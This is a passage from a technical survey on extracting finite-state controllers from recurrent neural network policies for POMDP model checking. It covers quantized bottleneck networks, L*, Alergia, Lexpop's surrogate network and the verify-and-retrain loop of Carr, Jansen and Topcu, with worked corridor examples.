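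For example, suppose an encoder output of 0.62 rounds to 1, and the error is the squared distance between the rounded value and 0.2. The error is 0.64, and its derivative with respect to the rounded value is 1.6. The estimator applies this derivative to the encoder output. With a step size of 0.1, the output falls to 0.46, which rounds to 0, and the error drops to 0.04. The next step uses a derivative of −0.4 and moves the output up to 0.50, exactly on the threshold, so the unit may jump back to 1. Hudák and colleagues list the estimator's biased gradients among the method's weaknesses.

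### Insertion and fine-tuning

Koul and colleagues insert the first QBN between the layers that compute the features and the recurrent layer, and the second between the recurrent layer's output and its input at the next step. They describe both as wires that pass a signal on with some noise. If the QBNs reproduced their inputs perfectly, inserting them would not change the network's behaviour. They call the resulting quantized network a Moore machine network. Neural networks still compute its memory updates and actions, but its memory is always one of finitely many codes.

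Reconstruction is never perfect, and an error in the memory loop can affect every later step. If performance suffers, Koul and colleagues fine-tune the quantized network on recorded runs of the original, training it to match the original's probability for every action. Training it only to choose the same action was significantly less stable. A likely reason is that the probabilities contain more information, since the chosen action is the same whether its probability was 51% or 99%.

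Fine-tuning therefore aims at fidelity and not directly at reward. But it uses only histories from the recorded runs, so the quantized network may still behave differently from the original after other histories.

The method needs the original network as a guide. Koul and colleagues also tried to train quantized networks from scratch, but found it difficult on non-trivial problems and never obtained a high-performing one for Atari games.

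### The transition table and its minimization

Koul and colleagues then turn the quantized network into an explicit controller. They run the network and record the previous memory code, the feature code, the new memory code and the action at each time step. Each of the p different memory codes becomes a memory node, and each of the q different feature codes becomes an observation. A p × q table holds the next node for every combination of node and observation that occurred.

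In the corridor the observations are already finite, so only the memory needs rounding. If h starts at 0, the runs of the quantized network fill this table:

| Node | cue-L | cue-R | corridor | junction | goal | trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | – | – | – | – |
| +1 | – | – | +1 | +1 | +1 | – |
| −1 | – | – | −1 | −1 | −1 | – |

Runs fill only eight of the eighteen entries, because the agent sees the cue only at the start, when h is 0, and never reaches the trap.

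A table built this way usually has more nodes than it needs, because training does not prevent several codes from serving the same function. When every entry is filled, a standard procedure finds the smallest equivalent machine. The University of Cambridge's *Sequential Logic Simplification* describes it for Moore machines. The procedure first groups states into blocks by output. It then splits any block whose members move to different blocks on the same input, until no more splits are needed. Each remaining block becomes one state. Koul and colleagues also merge observations that have the same effect in every node.

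Empty table entries complicate minimization. Koul and colleagues cite an algorithm that Paull and Unger published in 1959 for machines with unspecified entries. Such an algorithm can fill an empty entry with any value, so it can merge two nodes unless their filled entries conflict. In the corridor table, nodes 0 and +1 have no filled column in common. Merging them gives a controller that starts in the "left" node and moves to the other on a right cue, the same two-node controller that solved the corridor earlier. Merging 0 with −1 instead works just as well and gives a controller that starts in the "right" node, so the smallest machine is not unique. Finding a smallest machine is also harder than with a full table. *MeMin*, a program from Saarland University for exact minimization of such machines, does this by solving a series of Boolean satisfiability problems.

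### Tests with a known answer

Koul and colleagues tested the method first on tasks for which they knew the correct machine. Their Mode Counter environments have four modes and one correct action for each. The agent does not see the mode, and it receives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode only if it acted correctly at every step. Three versions need different kinds of memory:

- In Amnesia, the mode changes at every step and each observation reveals it, so the agent needs no memory.
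- In Blind, the observations are random numbers, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent has to count steps.
- In Tracker, a mode can last several steps and only the first observation reveals it. The agent has to remember the mode and also count, in order to know when the next informative observation will arrive.

The networks had eight hidden units and learned by imitating an optimal policy, which they matched on all the imitation data. For each environment, Koul and colleagues tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes, with four or eight units in each QBN. Four of the twelve quantized networks were perfect as soon as the QBNs were inserted, and fine-tuning made seven others perfect. The largest improvement was in Blind, where fine-tuning raised one quantized network's score from 78% to 100%.

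All eleven gave the correct minimal machine, which has four nodes for Amnesia and ten each for Blind and Tracker. The machines were larger before minimization, with up to 91 nodes for Tracker. (The published table also lists a Blind machine that grows from five nodes to ten, which must be a misprint, because minimization cannot add nodes.)

The exception was a Tracker network with four units in each bottleneck, which scored 98%, failing one of 50 episodes. Its machine had 58 nodes before minimization and 50 after, five times as many as the correct one. Neither QBN caused failures on its own, so Koul and colleagues attribute the result to the combined error of the two.

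The second set of tasks was the Tomita grammars, seven simple languages of 0s and 1s that researchers often use to test extraction methods. The network reads a string and either accepts or rejects it. The alphabet is finite, so Koul and colleagues needed a QBN only for the hidden state, and they tried QBNs with eight and sixteen units. Eleven of the fourteen quantized networks classified all 100 test strings correctly without fine-tuning. The machines extracted from them had between 13 and 316 nodes, which minimization reduced to between two and five nodes.

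The size of the bottleneck can matter a lot, as it did for the fifth grammar, which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. With eight units the quantized network reached only 96%, and its machine still had 115 nodes after minimization. With sixteen units it reached 100%, and minimization reduced 316 nodes to the correct four. The method did not find the correct machine for the sixth grammar, which requires the numbers of 0s and 1s to differ by a multiple of three. Three nodes are enough for this, one for each remainder, but the extracted machines had 11 and 12 nodes. The original network was only 99% accurate on that grammar.

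These tests show that the method can recover the machine that solves a task. They are weaker evidence that this machine matches the network, because rounding can repair a network's faults, as it does in the corridor. The test strings had at most 50 symbols, so they may not reveal the kind of errors that Omlin and Giles found in their networks on long strings.

### Six Atari games

No one knew in advance what a correct machine would look like for Atari games. The observations were 80 by 80 pixel images, and the networks had 32 hidden units. Koul and colleagues used 64 or 128 units for the memory QBN and 100 or 400 for the feature QBN. A QBN with 64 units can produce about 3.4 × 10^30 codes, but the quantized networks used at most a few thousand of them.

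To make the training data for the QBNs more varied, Koul and colleagues ran each network normally for a random number of steps and then made it take random actions 30% of the time. The table gives the range over the four combinations of bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Network's score | Quantized, after insertion | Quantized, after fine-tuning | Nodes before minimization | Nodes after | Observations after |
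|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In four games, the quantized networks matched the originals or came very close. The smallest Pong machine has three nodes, one for each action, and ten observations. Each observation leads to the same node regardless of the previous node, so the machine needs no memory. The machines for Freeway and Bowling have only one observation, so their actions depend only on the time step. In Freeway the agent always moves up, and in Bowling it plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop.

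In the other two games, the quantized networks lost much of the score even after fine-tuning, keeping about half of it in Breakout and between 57% and 79% in Space Invaders. Koul and colleagues traced the losses to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the games. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The quantized network, unlike the original, doesn't do this, so the game times out.

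This failure matters for verification because safety specifications are often about rare situations. Training a QBN aims to reduce the average reconstruction error, and rare hidden states contribute little to that average, so the controller can be least faithful to the network in the situations a specification covers.

### What the empty entries do to the machine

The Atari games in these experiments were deterministic, so the small machines are less informative than they look. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same group, examined the machines before minimization and counted their decision points, the nodes from which different observations lead to different next nodes.

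Before minimization, one Pong machine had 383 nodes, 369 observations and no decision points, so it was a fixed sequence of actions. After minimization, it had three nodes, all of them decision points. A Boxing machine went from 1,274 nodes with no decision points to 19 nodes that were all decision points.

Minimizing a full table could not add decision points, because a node with the same successor for every observation still has only one successor after merging. The extra decision points must therefore come from empty entries. The Pong table has about 141,000 entries, and recorded runs that follow a single path fill few of them. The algorithm is free to choose the rest, which lets it merge hundreds of nodes into a small machine that reacts to the screen and needs no memory. The large machine plays from memory and ignores the screen, but both score 21.

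Danesh and colleagues concluded instead that minimal machines are hard to interpret because they merge situations that mean different things to a person. They also tested whether the remaining decision points mattered. They removed the branches at each point one by one, starting with the least used, and kept a removal if the score did not fall by more than a threshold. In all seven Atari games they could remove every decision point without lowering the score. In one Pong machine, the choice between three loops depended on a slight difference in the ball's starting position between even and odd rounds, and one loop was enough to win every point.

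Empty entries have more serious effects when the environment is random, because later runs may need them. Danesh and colleagues also tested Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. One machine scored 204.9 with 1,389 nodes before minimization and 147 with 19 nodes after. If minimization had preserved the machine's behaviour for every input, the score would have changed only through sampling noise. The algorithm's choices for empty entries probably explain much of the loss. In random versions of the Atari games, different runs visited mostly different nodes, so further runs would keep adding rows to the table instead of filling its empty entries.

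A model checker needs every entry that the controller can use in the POMDP, including entries for rare events. An event that occurs in one run out of a thousand has a 0.90 probability of being absent from a hundred recorded runs. Koul and colleagues do not say what their machines do on reaching an empty entry. An engineer could fill it arbitrarily, for example by keeping the controller in its current node. The model checker would give a correct result for that controller, but the controller would no longer imitate the quantized network after the rare event.

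### Filling the table by query

The quantized network itself has no empty entries. It can compute a next node for any code and any observation, including combinations that never occurred in a run. When the observations are finite, as in the POMDPs that model checkers handle, this gives a complete table:

1. Begin with the initial node.
2. For each observation, decode the node into a hidden vector, apply the quantized network's memory update, and round the result. Record the next node and the action probabilities.
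3. Do the same for every new node, until no new nodes appear.

The search must end because there are at most 3^B nodes. It resembles the search by Omlin and Giles, but here each node stands for exactly one hidden vector, which the decoder produces from the node's code, so a single query determines each transition table entry. Without rounding, such a search may never end. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for ordinary recurrent networks, in which each input sequence defines a state and states merge when their hidden vectors can no longer be told apart. This version would never end on the unrounded corridor network, because h never repeats a value from cell to cell.

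For the corridor, eighteen queries fill the whole table. From node 0, the controller stays in node 0 in a corridor cell. At the junction, it stands still in node 0 but turns left in node +1. These two nodes therefore conflict, and the smallest machine has three nodes instead of two. Both machines behave identically in this POMDP because the agent never reaches the junction in node 0. A search can instead follow the induced Markov chain and query only the combinations of node and observation that occur in it. This search skips impossible histories, such as those with a second sign, and fills exactly the entries that the model checker needs.

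Hudák and colleagues query every combination of node and observation, then remove the unreachable nodes. Their largest observation set has about 158,000 members, so a three-node controller needs about 474,000 queries. This does not work for raw images, which are too numerous to list. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) use a QBN only for the hidden state. They take the memory updates from simulated runs and the action probabilities from queries.

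A network can also be structured so that the table is easy to read off. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, train models whose hidden state is a probability distribution over a fixed set of states. For each input symbol, a matrix gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Taking the most probable successor in every column gives a complete deterministic table. The researchers extracted controllers from a 4,335-parameter model that had learned to simulate Turing machines, and proved them equivalent to the program it had learned from. Rounding the probabilities also removes any small chance of moving to the wrong state, much as it keeps the corridor's memory at +1 or −1. The trained model itself is not rounded, so its proof needs further assumptions about its stability, which the researchers tested empirically.

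According to Hudák and colleagues, the QBN has two other limits. Each additional unit triples the number of possible nodes, so a user cannot directly ask for a controller with five nodes. The memory updates are also deterministic, so the method cannot produce the randomly switching controller that matches the corridor network whose probability of turning left varies with h. Hudák and colleagues replace the rounded units with a layer that has one unit for each memory node and can learn random updates using a technique called Gumbel-softmax.

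## Learning a controller from the network's behaviour

Some methods learn a small controller from the network's behaviour alone, without using its hidden states as quantization does. After a given history, the controller should take each action with the same probability as the network. These methods work for any architecture. The researcher can choose the histories to test or record runs of the network in its environment.

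### Learning from queries

Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns a finite automaton for an unknown language from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a string it gets wrong. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained recurrent network to answer both. Membership queries are easy to answer because the network can classify any string. For a policy, membership queries are replaced by output queries, which return the network's action after a given sequence of observations.

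Take the corridor network whose stored number h starts at 0, becomes 1 or −1 at a cue and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 in each corridor cell. It turns left at the junction if h is positive and right otherwise. L* fills a table in which each row is a sequence already seen and each column is a continuation. The entry is the network's action at the end of both. (Goal and trap are missing because the agent's actions no longer matter there.)

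| Sequence so far | cue-L | cue-R | corridor | junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | forward | forward | forward | right |
| cue-L | forward | forward | forward | left |
| cue-R | forward | forward | forward | right |
| corridor | forward | forward | forward | right |
| junction | forward | forward | forward | right |

Rows with the same entries count as one memory node. Only the row for cue-L differs from the first row, so it becomes a second node, and L* adds four rows to determine which node each observation leads to from there. The row for cue-L followed by cue-R matches the first row, and the other three match the row for cue-L. Every row now belongs to one of the two nodes, and L* proposes the familiar two-node controller after 36 output queries.

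The faulty corridor network, which gets stuck at the junction after twelve or more corridor cells, is harder. The same procedure gives a controller with three nodes (no cue, left and right) that never loses the cue. The shortest sequences that reveal this error consist of a cue, twelve corridor cells and the junction. If an equivalence query returns one of them, L* can add all its endings as columns, such as "three corridor cells, then the junction". Rows with different numbers of cells then differ, and L* learns a controller that matches the network. This controller has 25 nodes, with twelve for each cue to count the cells and one for a lost cue. L* therefore reproduces the fault that rounding in the loop had repaired, but only if an equivalence query finds a sequence that reveals it.

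### Why equivalence queries need an approximation

Marzouk and de la Higuera's result implies that no algorithm can answer equivalence queries for every network. The problem is no easier for a black-box system. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, points out that even after testing every input sequence of length n, a sequence of length n + 1 may reveal a difference. Equivalence becomes decidable if the engineer knows the maximum number of nodes the system can have.

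Chow's W-method gives a finite set of tests when the maximum number of nodes is known. Suppose an engineer knew that 25 nodes are enough for the faulty corridor network. After each transition of the three-node proposal, the method tries every sequence of up to 22 further observations, followed by a sequence that distinguishes the nodes. With four possible observations, this makes about 2.8 × 10^14 tests.

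Practitioners therefore test a sample. If they draw observations uniformly at random, a new cue usually arrives long before the twelfth corridor cell, and only about one cue in 1.6 million leads to the failure. Runs in the POMDP reach it 7% of the time. The environment is thus a good source of tests for a policy, but a poor one for rare events. A tester can also use the proposed controller as a guide, going to each of its nodes in turn and continuing at random from there. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues apply this kind of model-guided testing to recurrent classifiers in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*.

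Weiss and colleagues instead use the hidden states to look for errors. They divide the hidden space into regions, starting with a single one, and build a second automaton from the regions as Omlin and Giles did. Then they compare it with the automaton that L* proposed. When the two disagree on a string, the network's output on that string determines which is wrong. If L*'s automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample. If the regions are too coarse, a classifier splits one of them in two, and the comparison starts again.

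Every string that L* receives in this way reveals a real error, so each state of the final automaton reflects a difference in the network's behaviour. But the search stops when the two automata agree, even if both differ from the network. In one experiment, the search accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud also combine L* with a partition of the hidden space, using hyperplanes to divide it.

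The method works well on networks that have learned a small automaton. Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven Tomita grammars from networks with 100 hidden units per layer, in under two seconds each. For 36 of the 54 networks they trained on random regular languages, the search ended with exactly the right language within 30 seconds. On some of the same networks, Omlin and Giles's grid often produced more than 60,000 states and was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

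L* works poorly on networks that have not learned a small automaton. One LSTM correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings as email addresses or not, but L* soon found that it also accepted "25.net", which is not an address. After 178 seconds L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next round ran out of time. The failed extraction still exposed errors that the test set had missed.

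For a network with no finite equivalent, such as the coin network, the proposed automata can keep growing. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare L* with another query algorithm, KV. KV needs n rounds to learn an automaton with n states, which makes it easier to stop early when the network's behaviour does not fit any finite automaton.

### Queries about POMDP policies

A policy differs from a string classifier in that many observation sequences can never occur. Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues adapted L* to this case in *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024). They learned controllers from policies that the model checker Storm had computed using beliefs, rather than from networks, but their method needs only a policy that can answer queries.

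Their table has two special entries. "Don't care" marks a sequence for which the policy has no entry, typically because the sequence cannot occur, so the controller may do anything there. "Don't know" marks a sequence that can occur but for which the policy has no action, because Storm stopped exploring before reaching it. Koul and colleagues' transition tables leave a blank both for impossible events and for possible events that were not recorded.

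Bork and colleagues tried treating "don't know" as "don't care" and minimizing again. This raised the probability of success from 0.14 to 0.23 in a refuelling task, but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.67 in a grid with holes to avoid. They also tried choosing actions at random, with the same frequencies as the rest of the controller for the same observation, which raised the probability in the grid to 0.90. Such changes may improve the controller, but it then no longer imitates the original policy.

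The equivalence check always ends, because a policy from Storm covers finitely many beliefs and the check tests only one of the sequences that lead to each. More than 80% of the controllers had fewer than ten nodes, and in one case 12 nodes replaced 4,517 states.

A network answers every output query, so the table has no "don't know" entries, but there is also no finite list of beliefs to check. Networks that sample their actions are a further problem because L* compares rows exactly. If the probability of turning left changes slightly with every corridor cell, every cell produces a new row and the table never closes. Treating close probabilities as equal does not divide them into consistent groups. With a tolerance of 0.05, 0.50 matches 0.54 and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 does not match 0.58.

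### Merging states with Alergia

Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina introduced in 1994, expects this kind of randomness. It takes recorded runs and uses statistical tests to decide which histories belong together. Hudák and colleagues use a variant of it as one of their two extraction methods:

1. Combine runs that begin in the same way into a tree. Each node of the tree is a history, and each branch carries an observation, an action and the number of runs that followed it.
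2. Take two nodes and test, for each observation, whether the network chose its actions with similar frequencies after both. Repeat the test for the nodes below them.
3. If no test finds a significant difference, merge the two nodes and everything below them, and add up the counts.
4. When no more merges are possible, divide the counts to get the probabilities of actions and memory updates.

Suppose we record 10,000 runs of the corridor network that always turns correctly. Of the roughly 5,000 runs with a left cue, about 1,000 go straight to the junction, and all of these turn left. About 800 reach it after one corridor cell and also turn left, so the two histories merge, as do all longer ones with a left cue. The histories with a right cue stay separate because the agent turns right. The start of the run shares no observations with later nodes, so it can merge with one of them. The result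 is again the two-node controller.

The choice of statistical test matters when the network acts at random. Consider the corridor network that turns left with probability (1 + h)/2. It always turns left straight after a left cue, but only 95% of the time after one cell, so the counts are about 1,000 out of 1,000 and 760 out of 800. The original test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, separates two frequencies f₁ and f₂, from n₁ and n₂ observations, if

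|f₁ − f₂| > √(½ · ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where α is the significance level. For α = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.091, so a difference of 0.05 is too small and the nodes merge. A χ² test on the same counts gives a statistic of 51, far above the critical value of 3.8, and keeps them apart. Hudák and colleagues chose the χ² test because it distinguishes memory nodes better. The price is a slightly larger controller that takes longer to verify.

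If a finite controller underlies the network, Alergia is guaranteed to converge to a controller with the same structure as the number of runs grows. The guarantee does not specify how many runs are needed, and too few can produce a misleading controller. In a small sample from the faulty corridor network, the roughly 7% of runs that get stuck are spread over so many corridor lengths that no single comparison has enough data to show a difference. After merging, the controller gets stuck at random on about 7% of its visits to the junction, even straight after the cue. Its success probability is about right, but it misrepresents why the network fails. With 10,000 runs, dozens reach the junction after exactly eleven cells and dozens after exactly twelve, which is enough for the tests to keep those histories separate.

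The guarantee covers only finite controllers in which the current memory node, observation and action determine the next node, because each node in the tree has one branch for each pair of observation and action, and merging preserves this. A controller can match the (1 + h)/2 network by switching nodes at random, but the guarantee does not cover it, since its memory changes by chance even though the agent in the corridor always moves forward. Alergia would instead keep adding nodes as the data grew, one for each corridor length it could distinguish.

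State merging also works for classifiers. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) extracts faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages. The technique can model the environment as well as the policy. *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (Muškardin and Tappler, 2022) applies a version of Alergia to an agent's experience and gives the agent the resulting model's states as extra observations.

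### Training the network in Lexpop

Hudák and colleagues' procedure, Lexpop, trains a recurrent policy by reinforcement learning, extracts a controller with Alergia or a method of their own, and evaluates the controller with Storm. The POMDP is known from the start, but training uses it only as a simulator. The simulator runs 256 copies of the environment in parallel, which provides enough experience for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy has an LSTM layer with 32 units. On single POMDPs, training takes about 23 minutes and extraction takes two to eight minutes.

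The training objective differs from the specification. For a specification about the probability of reaching a goal, the agent receives a reward of 40 at the goal. Training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, so the goal reward falls to about 24 after 100 steps. The specifications have no discount, but a factor closer to 1 (0.999) made training unstable, and 0.99 changed the best solution significantly. The final result is valid even if these choices are poor, because Storm evaluates the controller on the original specification.

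In many of the benchmark POMDPs, some actions are illegal in some states. During training, the simulator replaces an illegal action with a random one without telling the agent. When collecting data for extraction, Hudák and colleagues instead remove the illegal actions before the network chooses, so the controller imitates a modified version of the trained policy. Removing them made extraction more stable but slightly affected performance.

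### A surrogate network with one unit per node

The extraction method that Hudák and colleagues developed themselves trains a second network, a surrogate, to imitate the first. Its memory is a vector m with one component for each memory node. In the finished controller this vector is one-hot: one component is 1 and the rest are 0, so the vector names a node. At each step, the surrogate

1. combines m with the new observation in a recurrent layer, which gives a vector h;
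2. computes a probability for each action from h;
3. computes a vector p from h, with one number for each node that it could move to next;
4. draws the next m at random, with probabilities given by the softmax of p, which turns the numbers into probabilities proportional to e^p.

Step 4 blocks training by gradient descent, just as rounding does. The Gumbel-softmax technique replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. It adds independent random numbers g from the standard Gumbel distribution to the components of p, and computes

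m = softmax((p + g) / τ)

where τ is a temperature. Picking the largest component of p + g would select each node with exactly the right probability. The softmax approaches that choice as τ goes to zero, but for any positive τ it changes smoothly with p.

In the corridor, a controller that switches nodes with probability 0.05 per cell has p = (ln 0.95, ln 0.05) ≈ (−0.05, −3.00). If the random numbers are 0.37 and 2.25, the sums are about 0.32 and −0.75, so the memory should stay in its node. With τ = 1, the formula gives m ≈ (0.74, 0.26), a mixture of the two nodes. With τ = 0.1, it gives (0.99998, 0.00002). Hudák and colleagues lower the temperature during training so that the mixtures come close to single nodes.

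The training data are the observations and actions from about a million steps of the original policy. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the surrogate gave to the action the policy took. If the policy turns left 95% of the time after some history, the loss is smallest when the surrogate also turns left with probability 0.95. The surrogate's layers are larger than the policy's so that it can do as much as possible without memory, and dropout in the recurrent layer limits its reliance on memory.

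Hudák and colleagues built this design to address three faults of the quantized bottleneck: the exponential number of possible nodes, the deterministic memory updates and the biased gradients. The surrogate limits the controller's size, because k units give at most k nodes and the user chooses k. It also allows random updates, since it learns a probability for each next node. Training no longer treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1, and the gradients are correct for the smoothed network. But the smoothed network can store information in a mixture of nodes, which the controller cannot, so a difference between them remains as long as τ is above zero.

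Aichernig, König and colleagues (2024), in *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks*, had used a similar design to learn deterministic automata from recorded traces of a system. Their memory is also a vector of probabilities over states, but without random noise. A penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the largest component, pushes the vector towards a single state. The penalty is about 0.36 when *p* is 0.7 and 0.02 when *p* is 0.98. The method can also find the number of states. It starts from the size of the prefix tree, extracts and minimizes an automaton, and trains again with the smaller number until the size stops falling. In tests on the Tomita grammars and three Bluetooth devices, this found the correct minimal automaton in every case. The method requires perfect accuracy on the training traces, which is impossible when the traces come from a stochastic policy.

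### Reading the controller off the surrogate

After training, Hudák and colleagues query the surrogate for every pair of memory node and observation. They set m to the node's one-hot vector, feed it in with the observation, and record the action probabilities and the next-node probabilities.

Aichernig and colleagues record only the transitions that occur in their traces, so their automaton can have gaps. Lexpop's table has no gaps, but some of its entries may not match the original network's behaviour. With the largest observation set, a three-node controller has about 474,000 entries. A million steps of data would cover each entry only about twice if they were spread evenly, and real runs visit some observations far more often than others. The surrogate fills in the entries that the data doesn't cover by generalizing from similar observations, without consulting the original network, whereas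 every entry of an L* table comes from the network itself. Alergia's controllers have the same weakness as Lexpop's, since they too depend entirely on sampled runs.

Directly training a network with discrete memory would avoid imitation. Hudák and colleagues tried this by using the surrogate's design for the policy during reinforcement learning, but the discrete memory hampered exploration and learning was much slower. Koul and colleagues had earlier had similar difficulty training quantized networks from scratch.

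### What access to the hidden state is worth

The methods differ in how much control they give the user and in the policies they can represent.

| Method | Number of nodes | Large observation sets | Random behaviour | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized bottleneck | up to 3^B, then minimization | works on images, with a second bottleneck | random actions, deterministic memory | none |
| L* with a network | as many as the queries reveal | table grows with every observation | exact matching rarely works | exact only with perfect equivalence queries |
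| Alergia | depends on data and test | few runs share a history | random actions, memory fixed by observation and action | converges if a finite controller underlies the network |
| Lexpop's surrogate | the user sets a maximum | one query per node and observation | random actions and memory | none |

A controller's size affects verification time because the model checker works on pairs of environment state and memory node. In the single-POMDP experiments, Lexpop's surrogate always had three nodes, while Alergia's controllers had between four and twenty on average and in the worst case took six times as long to verify. But a small limit on memory can hurt performance. In one robust benchmark, a version of the surrogate with continuous memory matched the policy's performance while the controller did worse, so Hudák and colleagues attribute the gap to the memory limit rather than poor training.

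Large observation sets rule out plain L*. For a POMDP with 158,000 observations, the first table would have about 25 billion entries. Alergia can still run, but few histories repeat, so its tests have little data and tend to allow merges. This may partly explain why it found only four nodes in that POMDP but twenty in a maze with 22 observations, though the tasks also differ in how much memory they need.

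A method that uses only the network's actions can prove that its controller matches the network only if the engineer can bound the number of nodes in advance. Even then, the W-method needs too many tests for all but tiny cases. An engineer with access to the hidden state can avoid this problem by finding a suitable region of hidden states for each memory node and proving equivalence by induction. Neither the quantized bottleneck nor the partition of Weiss and colleagues includes this proof, so in practice the white-box methods offer no stronger guarantees than the black-box ones.

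## The verify-and-retrain loop of Carr, Jansen and Topcu

Even when a controller fails its check, the model checker has computed the probability of success from every pair of environment state and memory node, so an engineer can see where the controller goes wrong. Carr, Jansen and Topcu use this information to decide what to improve, then extract and check a new controller. Carr and colleagues developed this loop over three papers. In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), they wrote the controller's memory by hand. In 2020, they extracted the memory from the network with a quantized bottleneck, and in 2021 they added an automaton that keeps track of the specification.

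One round of the loop goes as follows:

1. Solve the POMDP as if the agent could see the environment's state.
2. Run the resulting policy and record the observations and actions.
3. Train an LSTM to predict the recorded action from the observations and actions so far.
4. Extract a finite-state controller from the LSTM.
5. Build the induced Markov chain and compute the probability that it satisfies the specification.
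6. Stop if the specification holds. Otherwise, find the pairs of state and node that are critical to the failure. Then either allow the controller more memory and return to step 4, or record new runs and return to step 3.

### A teacher that sees the state

The policy from step 1 acts as a teacher. It takes little compute to find, because full observability removes the difficulty of a POMDP, and standard algorithms can solve Markov decision processes with millions of states. In the corridor, the teacher observes whether it is at junction-L or junction-R and always turns correctly. The network observes only "junction", so it can predict the teacher's turn only by remembering the cue, and imitation alone teaches it to use its memory.

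The network cannot always copy its teacher. In Carr and colleagues' five-state example, three starting states look the same, and the teacher goes up from two of them and down from the third. A network trained on one run from each state goes up with probability 0.67 and down with probability 0.33. In their Navigation tasks, described below, the trained networks predicted 84% to 90% of the recorded actions.

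The teacher also gains nothing by gathering information. Suppose a cloth covers the sign in the corridor and the agent must use a step to lift it. The teacher's input already includes the correct side, so it never lifts the cloth, and no recorded run contains a cue. The network learns to turn left half the time and reaches the goal with probability 1/2. A two-node controller that lifts the cloth first would always succeed.

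Carr and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that they chose the teacher for its simplicity. They call the approach QMDP, after a heuristic that gives action a in belief b the value

Q_a(b) = Σ_s b(s) · Q_MDP(s, a)

where Q_MDP(s, a) is the value of a in state s under full observability. The heuristic accounts for the agent's present uncertainty, but assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next step. It therefore never pays to reduce it.

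When an environment is so large that even the fully observable problem takes a long time to solve, Carr and colleagues record runs in a smaller environment with the same observations and actions. This works in a grid where the agent observes only nearby obstacles, because the same observations occur in a grid of any size.

### Memory written by hand

In the 2019 version, a person writes the rule for when the controller changes its memory node. One such rule moves the controller to the next node whenever an observation repeats. The network receives the current node as an additional input. To build the controller, Carr and colleagues query the network for every pair of observation and node and record its action probabilities. The controller's memory therefore follows the handwritten rule and contains nothing from the network's hidden state.

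Counting repeated observations helps an agent work out how far it has walked along a row of identical cells, but it does not help in the corridor. The node depends on how often the agent has seen "corridor", not on which cue came first, so the controller reaches the goal with probability 1/2 however many nodes it has. A different rule would solve the corridor, but only someone who already understands the task could write it.

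The person also chooses the number of nodes. Carr and colleagues use a formula for each family of problems, for example c − 1 nodes for a grid with sides of length c.

### Memory extracted from the network

The 2020 version replaces the handwritten rule with a QBN for the LSTM's hidden state. Carr and colleagues put this QBN directly before the softmax layer, which turns the hidden state into action probabilities, whereas Koul and colleagues put their memory QBN inside the network's memory loop.

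The difference matters if only the softmax layer receives the rounded value. The LSTM then keeps computing with its unrounded memory, and each code is a rounded copy of that memory, so two hidden states with the same code can lead to different codes after the same action and observation. Rounding the corridor network's recorded values afterwards caused the same conflict.

In 2021, Carr and colleagues pointed out that one could record how often each next node occurs and use the frequencies as a random memory update. They decided against this because estimating the frequencies takes many samples. They also argued that additional nodes can imitate the random update, and that extra memory soon stopped improving performance in their experiments. Their controllers therefore update memory deterministically. For constructing the transition table, they refer to Koul and colleagues, whose rounding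 inside the loop prevents conflicts.

The check is still valid without the frequencies, because the model checker analyses the controller as built. But the missing frequencies can make the controller behave differently from the network, even if the controller performs well after memory is added.

### Finding the critical pairs

Suppose the extracted controller has one node and always turns left. The model checker computes a success probability of 1 from every state on the left side of the corridor and 0 from every state on the right side. A state is critical if its probability falls on the wrong side of a threshold, which the user can set separately for each state. Here the critical pairs are the single node paired with each of cue-R, corridor-R, junction-R and the trap. Carr and colleagues call this set the counterexample.

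A controller can satisfy its specification and still have critical pairs. The specification usually concerns only the probability at the start of a run, and a few bad states that the agent rarely reaches may hardly affect it.

To produce new training runs, Carr and colleagues start the agent in critical states. They also adjust the teacher's choices with a linear program. For an observation z, the program looks for one distribution over actions, π(z), that makes the worst state with that observation as good as possible:

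maximize min_s Σ_a π(z)(a) · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · p*(s′)

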